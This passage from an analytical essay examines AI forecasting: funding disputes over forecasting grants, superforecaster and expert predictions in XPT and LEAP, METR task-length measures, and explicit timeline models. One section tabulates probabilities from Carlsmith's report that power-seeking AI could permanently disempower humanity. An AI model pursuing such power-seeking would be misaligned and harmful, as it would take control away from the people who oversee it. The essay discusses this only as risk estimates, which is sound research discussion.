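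The study doesn't test Muehlhauser's second step, because nobody had selected these forecasters for accuracy. It does support the third, since averaging helped most with the 25-year forecasts, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate formula. The study also gives a reason not to rely on generalists alone for long-range questions, at least on technical subjects where causes are fairly regular.

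### The money and the dispute

Open Philanthropy paid for much more forecasting work than this. In 2019 it commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) later analysed the questions. Muehlhauser's AI governance team handled forecasting grants until the organisation set up a separate programme, which Tereick announced in February 2024 in *New Grantmaking Program*. The programme started with two full-time staff, and its main goal was to get forecasts used in high-stakes decisions.

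Metaculus received $2.75 million in April 2024 to improve its platform, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*. The Forecasting Research Institute received far more. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting* lists $6.3 million over three years, awarded in December 2022, and Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists a further $10.1 million over three years. (Good Ventures is the foundation that has supplied much of Open Philanthropy's money.)

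The separate programme lasted about two years. At the start of 2026 it was inviting applications for $8–10 million in grants, mostly for AI tools that make forecasts or help people reason. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving updated its *Request for Proposals* to say that it was winding down the programme, by then called the Forecasting Fund, and expected to support fewer projects than planned. It closed the fund on 30 March 2026, though it still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI. It gave no reason in either notice.

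Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction market Manifold for about a year, welcomed the closure. In 2026 he argued that the effective altruism community, which tries to fund whatever does the most good, should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that the community had spent close to $100 million on it. He wrote that work on other causes had freed hens from cages and saved some 200,000 people from dying of malaria, but that he knew of hardly any case where a forecast had led to a demonstrably better decision.

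Abramovitch accepts that funders should sometimes support projects that are unlikely to succeed, but says they must then stop funding the ones that fail. He notes that the money went mostly to platforms and tools, and argues that if decision-makers badly wanted forecasts, funders would instead be paying teams to answer important questions. He thinks the support has continued because people in the community enjoy forecasting as a game, and because it lets them feel productive when they move a market from 57% to 53%.

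Josh Rosenberg, chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote the main reply. He disclosed his interest, which is considerable because he co-founded the institute with Tetlock and others, and the two grants above total more than $16 million. Rosenberg wrote that the institute had informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and advised senior US national security decision-makers, but that he could not share most of the details.

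One example Rosenberg gave was the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants expected AI models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, and this forecast partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Rosenberg also rejected the comparison between forecasting research and work on hens and malaria. He preferred to compare it with think tanks or data publishers such as Our World in Data, whose influence is diffuse and hard to measure.

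He conceded that the impact of forecasting research was still far from what he had hoped, and that superforecasters' accuracy on AI progress had underwhelmed him. His optimism is mostly about the future, when AI may make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and let officials ask exactly the questions they care about, including questions about a policy's effects.

Abramovitch's argument about the evidence is the stronger one so far. The benchmark example shows that a funder used a forecast, but not that the forecast improved its decision, and the funder was also paying the institute. Confidential successes may be real, but they aren't evidence for anyone who isn't allowed to see them. However, Abramovitch applies his standard unevenly. He counts AI legislation among the tangible achievements of other grants, although it is just as hard to say how much any one grant contributed to a law.

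A forecast is worth paying for only if it could change what someone does. Funders could check this with fairly little effort by asking decision-makers to write down their intended choice before they see a forecast, then recording how often they change it and how those cases turn out. Prieto's review of the grant predictions measured their accuracy, but not whether making them improved any grants.

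Closing the fund may make forecasting grants harder to get without ending them. Forecasting projects presumably now compete for money with other work on AI, but Abramovitch himself expected Coefficient Giving to make at least $5 million in forecasting grants in 2026.

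## What superforecasters have predicted about AI

Open Philanthropy analyst Joe Carlsmith wrote a report on whether AI systems that seek power could permanently take control from humanity, and put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at 5%. Open Philanthropy later gave Good Judgment Inc. a $231,000 contract to have superforecasters review the report, answer the same questions and predict when AGI would arrive.

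### The review of Carlsmith's report

The reviewers first answered alone. They then challenged each other's views on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined them, and made their last updates in May 2023. The table compares their final medians with Carlsmith's numbers. The probability for each premise is conditional on the ones above it being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
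|---|---|---|
| Building powerful AI systems that plan strategically becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Nearly all humans permanently lose power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

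The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the rest. They disagreed with him most about whether an expensive failure would grow into a permanent loss of control.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each premise gives 5%, and multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%. But the superforecasters' median for the overall probability was 1%, five times as high, so the estimate depends heavily on how the question is asked. The medians for each premise don't have to multiply to the overall median. People may also fail to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, which would make their probabilities for the later ones too low.

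On the extra questions, the superforecasters gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. Assuming it did, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

Carlsmith became somewhat more sceptical of his own view but did not move far towards the reviewers' view. Their written arguments mostly hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their numbers on long-range questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less about AI than he does. He added that the last premise is largely about ethics, where a forecasting record is little help.

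Carlsmith's doubt about long-range questions is reasonable. The lack of persuasive arguments is a weaker reason for doubt because, as he acknowledges, good forecasters may differ from other people mainly in how much weight they give to familiar considerations.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was much larger. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants forecast alone, then in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed groups. The institute offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. For questions about later dates, it used "reciprocal scoring", which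 pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say.

The debate may have been more limited than this design suggests. One participant later wrote that there was barely any arguing in their subgroup, and that most superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments about AI in any depth.

Superforecasters and experts forecast when a single AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test against hostile questioners, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046 (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). Superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. AI experts gave 9%, 46%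 and 87%, but there were only five of them.

The answers changed a lot with the wording. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. That is hard to reconcile with their forecasts about Bostrom, and far below the 40% that Good Judgment's reviewers gave a few months later. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance, yet 38% agreed with the statement that AGI would arise within 50 years. Hadshar calls the participants' views apparently inconsistent, which seems fair. The spread between these answers deserves more attention than a precise year such as 2060.

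By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Four of those 38 were about AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
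| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters were further off on all four questions. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, but there superforecasters were closer. For example, superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. If superforecasters generally expect technology to change slowly, that would explain both results, because this expectation makes forecasts more accurate for technologies that disappoint but less accurate for AI.

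This helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a formula that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the formula. The formula had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen.

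The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to learn whose views on extinction to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and those views were all close to zero. Superforecasters' short-run record, including their errors on benchmarks, therefore neither supports nor disproves their low estimates of catastrophe.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public repeatedly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

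Panellists forecast whether, and in which year, more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, rather than directly forecasting when it would exist. This gives the question a way to resolve, but it also requires panellists to predict other people's opinions. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first LEAP report after an error involving this kind of question, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

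Superforecasters and experts both gave a median probability of 80% that it would happen before 2100. If it did, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts. Because these years assume it happens before 2100, they are earlier than the years by which forecasters would give it a 50% chance overall. For example, someone who gives an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens, gives about a 40% chance by 2047.

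The superforecasters now predicted much faster progress than in 2022, when their median forecast for a much easier set of tests was 2060. They had previously expected slower progress than experts did, but they now expected models to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years before the experts' forecast of 2030.

Those last forecasts use a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours for the end of 2026, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

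METR published its latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. He doesn't give the success rate, which is probably the 50% that METR usually quotes.

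Task lengths at 50% success can be roughly converted to lengths at 80%. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the best model's task length at 50% success was about 12 hours in March, which is eight times the 80% record in April. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50% means about five hours at 80%, well above what the panel expected for the end of the year. However, the measure has become very noisy, and the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

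### Todd's scoring

The writer Benjamin Todd, who joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, checked 18 months of forecasts from several groups. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July.

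Todd also got things wrong. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. He was more bullish than most of the panel, but the score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

Todd selected these forecasts himself, and he had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But he includes forecasts he got wrong, and he ranks superforecasters below experts, which agrees with the XPT's benchmark results. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. Superforecasters have done poorly mainly at predicting what AI can do and how fast AI companies grow. It is much less clear that they have underestimated AI's effects on the rest of society.

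### Where the procedure strains

Muehlhauser's first step is to measure forecasters' accuracy, but few AI forecasts have been scored so far. Most of the XPT's questions remain open, and the next batch resolves in 2030. A forecast of AGI in 2047 can't be given a final score for decades unless AGI arrives early.

The scores that do exist also overlap, because all four benchmark questions depend on how fast AI improved between 2022 and 2025. If the questions were independent, the probabilities in the table would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. If they count one surprise four times, the evidence favours the experts by only two or four to one. Misses in different years are stronger evidence. Superforecasters also guessed low in contests that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, ran from 2021 to 2023, and *Artificial General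 Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that they were still too low in the second year. Alexander writes that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September.

The second step is to select people by their records, but superforecasters earned theirs mostly on geopolitics. Most governments and borders will be the same in six months, so it works well to start from how things usually go and adjust cautiously. That habit is less safe when rapid growth is the norm, and forecasters must also decide which growth rate to use. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the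 new one, but the new one continued. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, early in a benchmark's life, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

Some XPT teams listed faster-than-predicted AI progress as an argument for shorter timelines. The counterargument, which is often correct in geopolitics, was that this gave too much weight to the recent past.

Aggregation, the third step, only cancels errors that differ between people. Suppose every forecaster's error is a shared part b plus an independent personal part with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average of n forecasts is then

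b² + σ²/n.

If everyone is 20 percentage points too low and personal errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, one forecaster's typical error is about 22 points. Averaging a hundred forecasters reduces the error only to about 20 points. Extremizing would increase the error, since doubling the log-odds of the superforecasters' 9.7% average on the benchmark outcomes would have lowered it to about 1%.

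Discussion can hide a shared error by making people agree. During the XPT, the spread of superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. Reciprocal scoring may have made this worse, since it rewards people for predicting the consensus even when it is wrong.

### Looking for better AI forecasters

In superforecasters' defense, experts have also underestimated AI progress. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that machine learning experts surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022 expected it to take years before AI could write a high school history essay. ChatGPT came out a few months later. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, in which the median date for AI solving a problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Even specialists in AI forecasting make this mistake. In January 2026, Cotra, who works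 at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the length of task that AI would complete with 50% reliability at the end of the year. By early March, she considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

AI experts may not always forecast better than superforecasters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters' predictions were the furthest below the results in Steinhardt's contests, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes experts' predictions as lower than forecasters' in the 2023 round. An organisation that replaced its superforecasters with typical AI experts might have predicted benchmark results somewhat more accurately, but the results would probably still have surprised it.

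A more useful response is to repeat Muehlhauser's second step with questions about AI. Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that typical experts had underwhelmed him too, and that research would help much more if it identified whom to trust. The institute is using LEAP to find "top AI forecasters". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* already provides a similar ranking, based on the scores of 421 people on questions about that year.

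If AI progresses quickly across the board, rankings like these will put the most optimistic forecasters at the top, even if they can't judge which developments are more likely than others. Selecting them would then amount to betting that AI will progress as fast in the next few years as it did in the last few. A good test therefore needs questions on which optimists do badly, such as whether AI will noticeably change employment by a certain date. About half of Epoch AI's questions were about AI's effects in the world rather than its benchmark scores, which should help.

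### Forecasts from models

Other forecasters build an explicit model of AI progress instead of polling people. The AI Futures Project's model combines estimates of computing power, how much AI speeds up programmers, and how well AI chooses experiments. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, reviewed the Good Judgment Project's evidence in 2019.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict far earlier dates than LEAP's experts do. They expect that, without a substantial deliberate slowdown, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The median LEAP expert's answers in the spring imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some of the gap may be due to timing, because the update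 followed six months of rapid progress, but most of it is real disagreement.

An explicit model lets a critic see and change the assumption that produces the date, but it still requires judgement. The November update relied most on METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and its guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the model's most aggressive version had given a speed-up that large a probability of under 4%. The dates also change quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

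Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times those AI manages in OpenAI's own work and 41 times those it manages at Google. If he is right, LEAP's superforecasters could be too low on METR's benchmark and still be closer than the modellers on when AI will replace professionals. The AI Futures Project checks its predictions against events, which it estimates have moved at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. That is a better record on the pace of AI than most superforecasters have, although the project graded its own predictions.
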